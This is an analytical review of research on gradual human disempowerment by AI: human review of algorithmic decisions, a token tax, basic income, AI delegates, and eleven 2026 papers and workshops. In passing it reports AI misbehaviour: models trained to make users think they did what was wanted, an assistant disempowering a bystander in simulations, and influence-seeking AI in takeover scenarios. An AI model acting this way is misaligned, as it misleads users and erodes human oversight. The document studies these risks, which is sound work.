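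How often people override algorithms seems to vary by setting. The Polish job center clerks almost never did. In a study of child welfare hotlines, staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when its score was wrong, perhaps because they knew other things about the families. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations. The wider evidence on courts is weak, since more than half of the 22 observational studies in a meta-analysis had a serious risk of bias.

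Overriding an algorithm more often does not always improve decisions. *Man and machine* reports that some departures from an algorithm's advice may reflect judges' racial bias. It also describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's predictions did better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. Keeping people in such decisions sacrifices some accuracy, and the loss will probably grow as AI improves. Supporters of a minimum human role should admit this loss, because their argument is about keeping control rather than getting each decision right.

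*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software built and tested by AI, gives conditions for real review that can serve as indicators. Reviewers must be able to do the task unaided, which managers can test by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers catch without help. Reviewers also need more time than a competent review takes. If that time isn't available, the paper recommends letting the system act alone within preset limits instead of pretending that someone is checking. Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Overrides are another indicator, because a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing its work.

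*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers could see a range instead of a single score, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and have a sample of their agreements audited. An agency could test these measures cheaply by assigning them to officials at random. Where decisions have a right answer, it would count how many planted errors each group caught. Where they don't, as in university admissions, it could follow *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* and measure only whether showing a different score for the same applicant changes the decision.

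People affected by a decision can also appeal to have it corrected. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by how many appeals are filed, since people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. It recommends checking how often appeals succeed and whether a different person really re-examines the case.

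### Britain's proposed commitment to human control

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. AI should do what "we" want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

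None of the guardrails defines control in measurable terms. The announcement does not specify who "we" are, how often people must succeed when they step in, or what share of decisions they must be able to change. The government's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these may be more precise. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

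The proposal is mainly a response to AI systems that could build their successors without people. In a written answer to Parliament earlier in the year, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) similarly connected loss of control with models behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways. Gradual disempowerment can happen without unintended behavior. A government could meet all four guardrails while software that followed its instructions drafted every decision and tired officials signed them.

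Meaningful control over an AI system can be defined in measurable terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires the system's behavior to respond to people's reasons, so a system that people can stop only in an emergency fails. Tracing requires that some person understand the system and be able to change it. A manager who is responsible only in name is not enough. Inspectors could test tracking by having a minister change a policy without warning, then counting how many of the system's next thousand decisions changed as the minister intended.

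### Taxing AI output

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI use. Developers usually charge for their language models by the token. A 10% tax on $1 of usage would raise 10 cents for the government of the country where the customer is.

Governments may need such a tax because a falling labor share limits what they can raise from wages. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most revenue that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of output:

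*R* = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, labor taxes can raise at most about 46% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to about 9.5%.

The companies that run AI models in their data centers would collect the tax. The first step of an audit would be to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, the tax would be a standard amount for that type of model, as with Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues present enforceability as one of the tax's two main advantages, but they concede that nobody has solved the first two steps, so for now every audit would need the intrusive third one. A company could also avoid the tax by running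 a freely available model on its own computers, where there is no sale to record. To prevent this, they propose tracking advanced chips through an international registry, but no such registry exists.

Part of the difficulty seems avoidable, because a tax set as a percentage of the bill is a kind of sales tax, and tax authorities already know how to compare a seller's invoices with its customers' records. They would need to count tokens mainly when a company sold AI as part of something else without pricing it separately.

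A larger problem is that the tax would exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would then pay no tax on that AI, while a student who used AI for help with an essay would pay the full rate. Irwin and colleagues also present the tax as a way to stop favoring machines over workers, but with this exemption it would do little of that and would mostly raise revenue.

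A token tax would raise money for the state but would not make the state need its citizens more. It could even make matters worse, because a government living on token taxes would, like an oil state, depend less on taxing its citizens. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive. Acting early might get the law passed, but it would not keep later governments responsive to their citizens.

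The first country to adopt the tax would face higher AI prices and possibly foreign retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, exempt small firms, and wait until AI profits are very large. They also accept evidence that innovative companies move to countries with lower taxes. A token tax should cause fewer companies to move than a profit tax would, because a company's customers stay where they are when it moves its headquarters.

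They recommend predicting the tax's economic effects with simulations of many artificial buyers and sellers. These simulations need realistic figures for how buyers respond to prices, which an AI company could supply by charging randomly chosen customers 10% more. Suppose a 10% tax would reduce taxable sales from $100 million to $80 million before tax. It would then raise $8 million instead of $10 million, and buyers would lose roughly another $1 million in value from purchases they no longer made (half of 10% of $20 million). If several countries introduced the tax in different years, researchers could also compare employment and revenue before and after. They would have to wait much longer to see any effect on how governments treat citizens.

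### An income or a share for everyone

Governments could give the revenue to people directly. Ten dollars a day for 8.2 billion people comes to

$10 × 365 × 8.2 billion ≈ $29.9 trillion a year

World output was about $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the World Bank's figure in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) is nearly the same. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, and the payments would take almost 24% of that. The cost is lower if each person instead receives what ten dollars buys in the United States, because most prices are lower in poor countries. By that measure, world output is about $222.8 trillion, and the payments would take 13%.

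These figures are gross, and the net transfer would be smaller because some people would pay more in extra tax than they receive, such as someone who gets $10 a day and pays $25. But much of the money would have to cross borders, and rich countries have never agreed to transfers on anything like this scale. A 10% token tax could fund the payments only if taxable AI sales reached $299 trillion a year, more than twice current world output.

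Optimists reply that growth from AI would make the cost small. For $29.9 trillion to be 5% of output, the world economy would have to be about 4.7 times its projected 2026 size. Reaching that size would take about 61 years at the 2.6% growth that the IMF projects at market exchange rates, 16 years at 10% growth, and six at 30%.

A bolder version of the reply is that a 1% stake in the AI companies would be enough to support everyone. For that stake to pay out $29.9 trillion a year, the companies would have to earn nearly $3,000 trillion a year, or about 24 times current world output. If AI made goods ten times cheaper, $1 a day would buy as much as $10 does now, and the companies would have to earn only 2.4 times current world output.

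Some things may not become cheaper, though. Suppose someone spends $5 a day on rent and $5 on everything else. If other prices fall by 90% but rent doubles because the owners of data centers bid for the same land, the same life costs $10.50 a day instead of $10. People may also lose their wages years before output has grown enough to replace them, and by the time it has, they may have little leverage to demand payment.

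A basic income addresses the last step in the argument, in which people who lose influence then lose their livelihoods. It could prevent absolute disempowerment without reducing relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution also shifts the burden onto the state, and a state can stop paying. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote and most had other income, so the cut was less serious for them than it would be for people with neither.

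Shares in companies might be harder to take away than a yearly payment, and they come with votes. A company could create one new share for every nine existing ones and distribute the new shares to the public, which would then own 10%. The existing owners would bear the cost, and investors might avoid the first country to require this. Whether people gain influence as well as income depends on the rules for selling and voting the shares. Many people who are short of money will sell their shares if they are allowed to. If sales are banned, a fund manager will probably vote on the public's behalf and hold the influence instead.

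Trials of cash payments have mostly measured income, work and health. A trial to measure residents' influence could randomly assign some towns to receive cash and others to receive voting shares of equal value in their local electricity company. Researchers would first record what residents wanted from the company, then check after five years whether it had moved closer to those wishes in the towns with shares than in the towns with cash.

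### AI that makes people more useful

Developers are mostly building AI agents to replace people, but Douglas would rather keep people economically useful for longer by building more AI that complements them. The proposals include benchmarks that score a person and an AI system working together, better interfaces for joint work, and research on how using AI affects people. These proposals address the first link in the argument, because employers still need workers as long as a person working with AI outperforms the AI alone.

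AI developers would do most of the work, and the first to do it would pay more for slower tests, because a joint benchmark needs people while an automated one can run overnight. It is also easier to train a model to make users think it did what they wanted than to ask a question at the right moment. Douglas hopes a good public benchmark would give companies an easy target, even if they don't care enough to build one themselves.

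Greenblatt doubts that any of this would help much, because companies already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, and full automation would probably follow soon anyway. Better tools for people may even bring full automation closer, because they attract investment to AI in general and rely on the same underlying abilities. Douglas wants tools like Cursor, which is used for coding, for other kinds of work, but Greenblatt doesn't consider Cursor a positive development for this problem.

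Douglas accepts that full automation is the likely outcome but thinks that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is unusually valuable, since people could use it to prepare. Suppose this period would run from 2027 to 2032 without complementary tools. If the tools made it start a year earlier and end a year later, it would last seven years instead of five. But if the extra investment also brought full automation forward by two years, the period would run from 2026 to 2031 and still last only five years.

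People also disagree about whether companies can be steered at all. A co-author of an essay on "the intelligence curse", the idea that powerful institutions will stop investing in people once AI does the work, commented that culture accounts for closer to 50% than 5% of the race toward autonomous AI. If so, a few good examples of complementary AI could redirect the industry. Another commenter thought that replacing people yields more than 99% of the value. An AI system that handles 90% of a clerk's cases saves an employer little if the clerk must still be there for the rest, so employers will always pay most for a system that replaces the clerk entirely. I find this second argument stronger for routine work than for work where customers want a person involved.

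A joint benchmark could settle part of the dispute if it compared the human-AI team with the AI alone, a comparison most companies have little reason to make. If a lawyer scores 40 on a set of contracts, the AI scores 70 and the two together score 75, the lawyer adds 5 points. If the next model scores 80 with or without the lawyer, the lawyer adds nothing. Researchers could test each new model with both ordinary tools and tools designed for joint work. If the lawyer's contribution lasted through more releases with the specially designed tools, Douglas would be right that design can postpone redundancy. The test would not show whether such tools speed up AI progress as a whole, which Greenblatt's objection partly depends on.

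### AI delegates and access to models

Greenblatt prefers three other measures: giving everyone an AI representative, requiring companies to let outsiders customize their models, and improving public awareness through transparency, regular releases and demonstrations of what AI can do. Greenblatt wrote the list in about an hour and a half and presents it as quick guesses.

Douglas is interested in AI delegates that bargain for people, a role close to that of Greenblatt's representatives. Suppose a data center's fans keep 200 households awake. Quieter fans cost $6,000, and each household would pay $50 for them, or $10,000 in total. Everyone could gain from a deal, but organizing 200 households is too much trouble. AI delegates could arrange the deal in seconds. Douglas thinks that making bargaining this easy would greatly reduce many of the dangers from AI, though not all of them.

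People can bargain this way only with what they already have. If the data center has a legal right to make noise, the households have to pay for quiet, and if they have no money, the noise keeps them awake. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a delegate could do for a laborer whom robots outperform at everything and who has nothing to offer. Delegates therefore work best for people who still have votes, savings or legal rights, which is a reason to provide delegates early.

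The commenter also doubted that the delegates could arrive early enough. While AI still depends on skilled users, corporate lawyers and government departments will get more from it than ordinary people will. By the time it doesn't, most people may already have lost their influence. Whoever runs the system could also corrupt it. For instance, a government could require every delegate to obey its laws above all else, then rewrite the laws. Another commenter replied that powerful groups such as parties, agencies and companies want different things, and that some would defend the delegates.

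Greenblatt's rule on customization is partly meant to prevent such corruption. It would require AI companies to give outside firms deep enough access to retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal adviser. Inspectors would check that the access was genuine, or independent organizations would hold copies of the models. Greenblatt compares this to Chromium, the shared software behind several competing web browsers. The companies could still earn about as much, but would lose much of their control over how people use their models. The first company to give this access would also take on security risks. Greenblatt would keep tight restrictions on uses such as making biological weapons.

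One reader objected that, even with such access, the companies would still draw power from their profits and their more advanced unreleased models. Greenblatt's call for more frequent releases addresses the unreleased models. On profits, another reader suggested that competition among the outside firms could lower prices.

Researchers could test delegates' loyalty directly by asking them questions on which the user's interest conflicts with the developer's or the government's, such as whether to cancel a subscription to the developer's own product. A welfare agency could estimate delegates' effect on people's influence by offering free AI advocates to randomly chosen people who appeal its decisions. A higher success rate among them would show that delegates help individuals, but not that they help people collectively, because the agency might respond by buying better AI for its own side.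 The trial should therefore run for several years and record what the agency does.

### What anyone has tried

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have evaluated how any of these interventions affects people's collective influence. For some of them, researchers have studied something similar for another purpose.

| Intervention | Closest thing that anyone has tried | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
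| Minimum human role | Human review in courts, welfare offices and job centers, studied mainly for accuracy, bias and override rates | Whether the rule keeps decisions responsive to people |
| Agency audits | RAND's audits, still in development in June 2026 | Whether an audit predicts what happens after deployment |
| Token tax | Digital services taxes in Europe | How buyers would respond, and whether the revenue makes governments less responsive |
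| Basic income or shares | Alaska's dividend and trials of cash payments | Whether recipients keep any say over the payer |
| Complementary AI | Tutoring software that gives hints, which avoided the loss of skill seen with unrestricted AI | Whether employers keep people for longer |
| AI delegates | Ordinary AI assistants, without any guarantee of loyalty | Whether delegates still help when institutions have better AI |

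Human review would be the easiest intervention to evaluate next, because many agencies already require it and could vary how it works from office to office without a new law.

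## Whether later work has built on earlier work

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues set three priorities for later researchers: distinguishing AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the point at which the loss of influence becomes critical, and measuring how well interventions work. By December 2026, a few teams had started working on the distinction, and some models had produced hypothetical thresholds. Nobody appears to have measured how an intervention affects people's collective influence.

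That is a modest amount of work for 23 months. But even a small, young field can build on its earlier work if its researchers use, test and correct one another's results.

### Eleven papers from 2026

Keyword searches in late 2026 found eleven papers, all from 2026, that discuss gradual disempowerment or a closely related measure in enough detail to classify. They are a sample, because keyword searches miss work that uses another name for the same problem.

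Two of the papers cite gradual disempowerment as a motivation or an objection. Five extend, criticize or apply it, three introduce a measure, and one reuses another team's categories. None repeats an earlier measurement or tests an intervention.

Of the two papers that mostly cite the idea, the one on military AI suggests that methods such as time series forecasting might detect a loss of control early, but it doesn't try one. The other, *How to Count AIs* (2026), is a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp". Near the end, it considers the objection that A-corps could lead to gradual disempowerment, since successful ones could accumulate wealth until AI systems controlled much of the economy. It replies that governments can tax and redistribute the wealth, and that people will still have the vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes lose their force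 once a state no longer needs its voters, so this reply assumes the point in dispute.

The five conceptual papers include Jedlička's critique and the token tax proposal by Irwin and colleagues. A third, by Sienicki and Sienicki, makes the definition more precise. They score people's influence from 0 to 1 and count disempowerment as permanent only if the score is low and people have lost every realistic means of recovering. A country under foreign occupation might score close to 0 for five years without meeting this definition. They don't specify how influence is distributed, so a score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has some say or one where half the people have all of it.

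### Two extensions by one author

The other two conceptual papers are both by Subramanyam Sahoo, and they show how an extension can add ideas without adding evidence.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three systems because people judge cultural change by preferences that the change may already have altered. People notice when they lose a job, but if their tastes have shifted, they may feel that they're getting what they want. AI can cause this shift by making content, choosing what people see, and replacing people as friends, mentors and opponents in argument. The point about preferences is useful because it implies that satisfaction surveys could miss the problem entirely.

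Sahoo then proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores: the share of attention that goes to human work, the share of decisions about what audiences see that have meaningful human oversight, the share of people's social time spent with other people, and the diversity of AI output compared with human culture. Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights. Sahoo has not calculated the index for any country, and trying it on made-up numbers reveals some problems.

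A regulator would have to step in when any score fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. This rule would miss slow declines, which an alarm for gradual disempowerment needs to catch. If the limit were 5 points and the share of social time spent with people fell by 4 points a year, the share would drop by 40 points in ten years without ever triggering a review.

The diversity score can also improve because human culture has shrunk. The score is the entropy (a measure of variety) of AI output divided by the entropy of human output. If people in a region write in 16 languages and AI writes in four, all equally common within each group, the entropies are 4 bits and 2 bits, and the score is 0.5. If people then stop writing in 12 of their languages, the score rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo proposes a minimum diversity score for AI systems, and accepts that the citizens' assemblies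 would have to reset the minimum if human culture became less diverse.

The worked example in the paper contradicts one of its formulas. Sahoo expects an AI companion that respects many cultures' customs to raise the score for social time. But that score depends only on how many hours people spend with each other and with AI. A companion that suits more cultures would probably attract more users and lower the score.

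The second paper is more ambitious. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that systems that compete for attention push governments toward visible crises and away from slow dangers. Officials who spend all their time on emergencies lose the ability to plan, so they delegate more to AI and lose still more ability. With the paper's baseline values, the model is

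*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − 0.08*D*ₜ − 0.09*U*ₜ)

Here *C* is people's capacity to challenge AI recommendations and *D* is the share of decisions they delegate. *U* is 1 in a year when they don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. If people delegate every decision and never use their capacity, it falls by 17% a year, to less than half its starting level after four years and about 5% after sixteen.

Sahoo reports that governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years under other assumptions about the rates, and treats the existence of such a point as a robust result. But nothing in the equation can make capacity rise, and a steady loss will eventually cross any threshold, so irreversibility is built into the model. One of the paper's charts shows capacity recovering under a package of reforms, a result the equation can't produce. The model of skill loss by Park and colleagues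 does include relearning, and adding a similar term to Sahoo's model would make it possible to test whether a point of no return exists.

Sahoo also checks the argument against US federal budgets, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 in constant dollars, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages can't both be right, because if $150 billion had been 86% of spending, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, and it was around $2.7 trillion. The percentages may be shares of the combined total for the two categories that Sahoo compared. Even with correct figures, the test would provide little evidence about AI, because governments couldn't use generative AI for most of the period.

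*Policy Myopia* also shows why a citation count would be a poor measure of progress. Sahoo cites Sharma and colleagues for the claims that feedback between institutions makes people irrelevant faster and that values built into governing systems outlast moral progress. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with a chatbot and measured neither effect, but a citation count would still include the reference.

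Some of the paper's ideas deserve a proper test. Sahoo suggests that a formal way to challenge AI decisions could make matters worse. People who saw that an agency had logged their complaint might trust it to delegate more decisions to AI, even if complaints almost never succeeded. An agency could test this by telling a random half of its applicants the true success rate of complaints, then asking all of them how much they would let the software decide.

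### Six measures, one of them with data

Three of the eleven papers mainly introduce a measure, and the conceptual papers define three more quantities. All six appeared between January and October 2026.

| Source | What it would measure | Data by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Share of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions | About 1.5 million conversations with Claude |
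| Moon and Boudreaux | Number, size and membership of the groups that can settle a decision | None from a real institution |
| *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* | What a person could have attained alone, minus what they can expect with an AI adviser | Illustrative examples |
| Sahoo, on policy myopia | Officials' capacity to challenge AI recommendations | Simulations and a budget comparison |
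| Sahoo, on culture | Human influence over culture, as a weighted average | None |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | People's effective influence, from 0 to 1 | None |

Competing measures are normal in a new field, and settling on one too early would be a mistake, but nobody has compared them. The measure by Sharma and colleagues covers distorted value judgments, while *Individual Disempowerment* leaves changes in people's goals for future work. An assistant could therefore look dangerous by the first measure and harmless in the second paper's model, and we can't tell how often that happens until both are applied to the same cases.

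Researchers could compare measures of human influence without a new theory. They could take 20 welfare offices that use AI to different degrees and rank them by who must agree to a decision, how well officials handle cases without AI, and how often officials catch planted errors. If the rankings mostly agreed, that would be evidence that the measures reflect the same thing. If an office ranked near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another, "human influence" would probably be several things that need separate names.

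*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people to use AI well, comes closest to reusing earlier work. It matches its author's existing learning outcomes to the types of disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues described. The outcomes fit distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions fairly well, but they fit emotional attachment and reliance less well, which the paper says may be a real gap in the course. It also warns that matching a finished course to a theory invites rationalization. Nobody measured whether students who took the course behaved differently.

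A trial could do that and repeat part of the original measurement at the same time. Researchers would teach the course to a random half of the students, then run the prompts published by Sharma and colleagues on conversations that students in both halves agreed to share. Suppose about 1 conversation in 200 has a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and the course cuts that in half. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would require roughly 9,400 conversations in each group, or 94 students with 100 conversations each. The real number would be higher because one student's conversations tend to resemble each other, but a single university could manage it.

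Research outside this debate also provides useful evidence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. When the assistant could intervene directly, one that worked out the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the generated settings, compared with 27% for one that tried to maximize the user's power to act. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander.

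These simulated worlds are too small for the 96% figure to be a forecast for society. But the experiment is directly relevant to the proposal to give everyone an AI representative, because it shows that loyally helping one person can leave another worse off. Unlike most of the eleven papers, it also provides a procedure that others can rerun with one thing changed.

### The project list and the workshops

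Douglas's May 2025 list of projects was the first attempt to organize follow-up work. Douglas guessed that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. By November 2025, seven people had taken up Douglas's offer to comment on one-page plans. If each of them spent that long on a project, the total would be 70 to 140 hours, or two to four weeks of full-time work for one person. The outcomes of the plans do not appear to be public.

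One project on the list was to find out when property rights had broken down in the past and what would make them more secure. Many people who are not worried about gradual disempowerment expect these rights to hold, and Douglas complained that existing models tend to take them as given. None of the eleven papers has this project as its main subject.

*Policy Myopia* is the clearest example of a mentored project. Sahoo wrote it as a fellow of Mentorship for Alignment Researchers, a program of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. Stephen Casper of MIT commented on the manuscript only after Sahoo had submitted it, and an earlier review might have caught the problem with its budget percentages.

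Researchers in the field have met mainly at a series of three workshops on what happens after AGI. Duvenaud, Douglas, Kulveit and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the original paper, organized the first in July 2025, alongside ICML. It had thirteen talks, eleven of which averaged about seven minutes, according to the running times listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. The organizers described only one talk, Tianyi Qiu's on AI and culture, as an empirical study.

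The exchange between Morgan MacInnes and Liam Patell, about whether competition makes states treat their citizens badly, came closest to one researcher correcting another. Patell's reply named a condition, that there are only two states. Rylan Schaeffer, a researcher in the audience, recorded MacInnes's conclusion in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025) as a claim about "sufficiently competitive conditions", and couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". Naming a condition, as Patell did, is useful because no case can count against the claim unless someone says how much competition is sufficient.

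In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud similarly wished the organizers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking still was. Duvenaud summed up the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025, on the first day of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Douglas was fairly encouraged by it: nobody had good answers about how the world could be nice for people after AGI, but participants seemed to be starting to converge on useful perspectives and "angles of attack". However, another attendee commented under Douglas's reflections that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about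 these questions and only partly because they are hard.

Both impressions can be accurate, because people can agree on how to approach a problem before any of them has worked on it in detail. Douglas's examples suggest that this happened. One takeaway was that a basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive, but the post gave no calculation, and a reader asked for a link to one. Without a calculation, the takeaway can influence what people believe, but nobody can check it or improve on it.

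Douglas also noticed that people mostly became less pessimistic when they saw others working hard, and more pessimistic when they thought about the problem themselves. Duvenaud had a similar worry after the first workshop, fearing that it would make experts look as if they were calmly handling the situation. The attendee's explanation suggests paying people to do the work, as RAND already does by employing researchers on its agency audits.

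The organizers planned a third workshop, to be held in Berkeley over two days in May 2026. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still framed its themes as open questions, such as whether any stable political system can preserve human values that don't help in competition. Several of the advertised talks were about what a good future might look like, a question Douglas had listed as a project a year earlier. David Krueger, a co-author of the original paper, was to speak on how a pause in AI development would work.

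### Who takes part and who pays

Anthropic has been closely involved, most of all through the study by Sharma and colleagues. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the study from outside the company, had earlier led a team there, according to Wiblin. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists a talk by Alex Tamkin of Anthropic in the draft program for December 2025, on when AI replaces people's work and when it supports it. Tamkin later co-wrote the randomized trial in which an AI agent's advice swayed specialists.

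Anthropic has data that nobody else could have used, and it published results that are unflattering to its product. Still, the only measure with substantial data covers a single assistant, Claude, and Anthropic decides who may see the conversations. Data from a second company would help more than another study of Claude.

None of the workshop listings identifies a speaker from RAND, which published the most developed formal measure of collective influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did have writers from several camps, among them Douglas and Duvenaud, their critic Tom Davidson, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had published a similar warning before Douglas and Duvenaud.

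There is little public information about the field's funding. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the first workshop. In *Policy Myopia*, Sahoo thanks the company Martian, along with Philip Quirke and Amir Abdullah, for financial support. Neither source gives an amount, so the field's own publications don't show how many full-time researchers it could pay or how long a study it could fund. Several of the most useful tests, such as following the same users or offices for years, depend on how much money is available.

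### Earlier warnings

People had described much of this danger, and used a similar name for it, before January 2025. Almost a year earlier, in an article for the Future of Life Institute titled *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, Eisenpress (2024) asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019. In its first half, AI becomes much better at achieving what people can measure than what they want. For example, it might reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime. Institutions follow the measures, and people slowly lose the ability to change course. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence eventually cause a more sudden breakdown.

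Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) is closer to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Critch imagined a world in which companies automate until they trade mainly with one another and use up resources that people need to survive. No single company causes the outcome, and replacing any one of them would not prevent it.

Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event causes a catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and economic disruption weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, needs no final shock, so the two accounts predict different things. Kasirzadeh's account implies that societies will take longer and longer to recover from crises. Under gradual disempowerment, a society could recover quickly each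 time while its people lost their say in how it recovered.

Most of the follow-up that is easy to trace collects opinions or classifies risks. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers how likely they thought various catastrophes were, and included both halves of Christiano's essay among the options. The answers varied widely, and the survey did not test any of the mechanisms. Sahoo cites a 2023 taxonomy of AI's risks to society by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Jedlička examines two accounts in detail, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues.

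The second half of Christiano's essay fared better in one respect, because researchers can study influence-seeking in a single AI model in a laboratory. Many now do, though they might well have done so without the essay. The first half describes a slower danger that involves a whole economy, so researchers had nothing comparable to study in a laboratory. This is probably a large part of why each new author has restated the slower danger from the beginning.

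But the earlier warnings did contain testable ideas, and existing social science bears on some of them. If Critch is right that a process carries on whoever takes part, changing a company's leaders should change little. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied executives who moved between large American companies and found that some of a company's choices about investment and debt depended on who was in charge. That counts against a strong version of Critch's claim, at least for companies that people run. Repeating the study every few years as companies automate would show whether the person in charge was starting to matter less, which Kulveit also expects.

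Critch and Christiano were both due to speak at the May 2026 workshop, Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future". The people who gave the different warnings now at least know one another's work.

### The press in October 2026

On October 19, 2026, nearly 21 months after the original paper, CBS News published its article on gradual disempowerment and wrote in the headline that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop". The reporter, Shaun Raviv, held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for news coverage of AI. Philanthropy thus helped bring the idea to a wide audience when there was one substantial data set on it.

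The next day, Landymore (2026) retold the story for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in workplaces, had told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at the top of a personal list of worries. Landymore added examples of students who let AI think for them, office workers whom colleagues mock as "meat proxies", and a hiking trip planned by AI that left people stranded on a dangerous mountain. These examples of individuals relying too much on AI might be early signs of a wider loss of influence. But bad guidebooks have also left people stranded on mountains, and none of the examples shows that a government or an economy has become less responsive to people.

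EconoTimes published a more cautious article within nine hours of the CBS story. Under the headline, it said that the 2025 paper describes "a possible future, not a measured outcome". The article also said that the paper gives no probability or timetable. Duvenaud has elsewhere given a personal estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but the paper contains no calculation that would lead to such a figure.

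## The case for doing the research now and the case for waiting

Few people work on gradual disempowerment, and many of those who might join them already work on other dangers from AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson suggests leaving most of the work for later. He expects gradual disempowerment to give more warning than AI takeovers and coups, which may become obvious only when it is too late to stop them. Powerful AI systems or people would also be pushing hard for a takeover or coup. Researchers could watch the early stages of gradual disempowerment and understand it much better than they can today. People close to losing everything would have a very strong reason to respond, and capable AI could help them unless it was badly misaligned.

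A colleague of Davidson's at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave similar reasons in an online discussion. The colleague thought people would probably foresee and prevent the bad outcomes, especially with AI's help, and that some of the likelier outcomes might be "alien" rather than bad. It also seemed to the colleague particularly hard to steer history away from the outcomes that would be bad. Opinions at Forethought varied, though, and the colleague believed Davidson was fairly worried about such scenarios.

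Someone replied that people in AI safety had already missed structural dangers, for instance by expecting companies to put safety ahead of competition. Foreseeing a danger also does little good if each person still gains by adding to it. They compared the colleague's reasoning to assuming that somebody else will deal with any real problem, and argued that a neglected problem may need a lot of work before anyone can make progress on it.

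Both sides therefore accept that progress is difficult now. Duvenaud calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than research on AI that turns against its developers. But the reply would justify early work on any hard problem, even one that nobody will ever solve. Supporting the reply requires evidence that early work makes later work easier, and so far there is little.

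### How long a loss stays reversible

Waiting is safe only if people can notice a loss, understand it and act while they can still reverse it. They may fail to do so even if the loss is slow.

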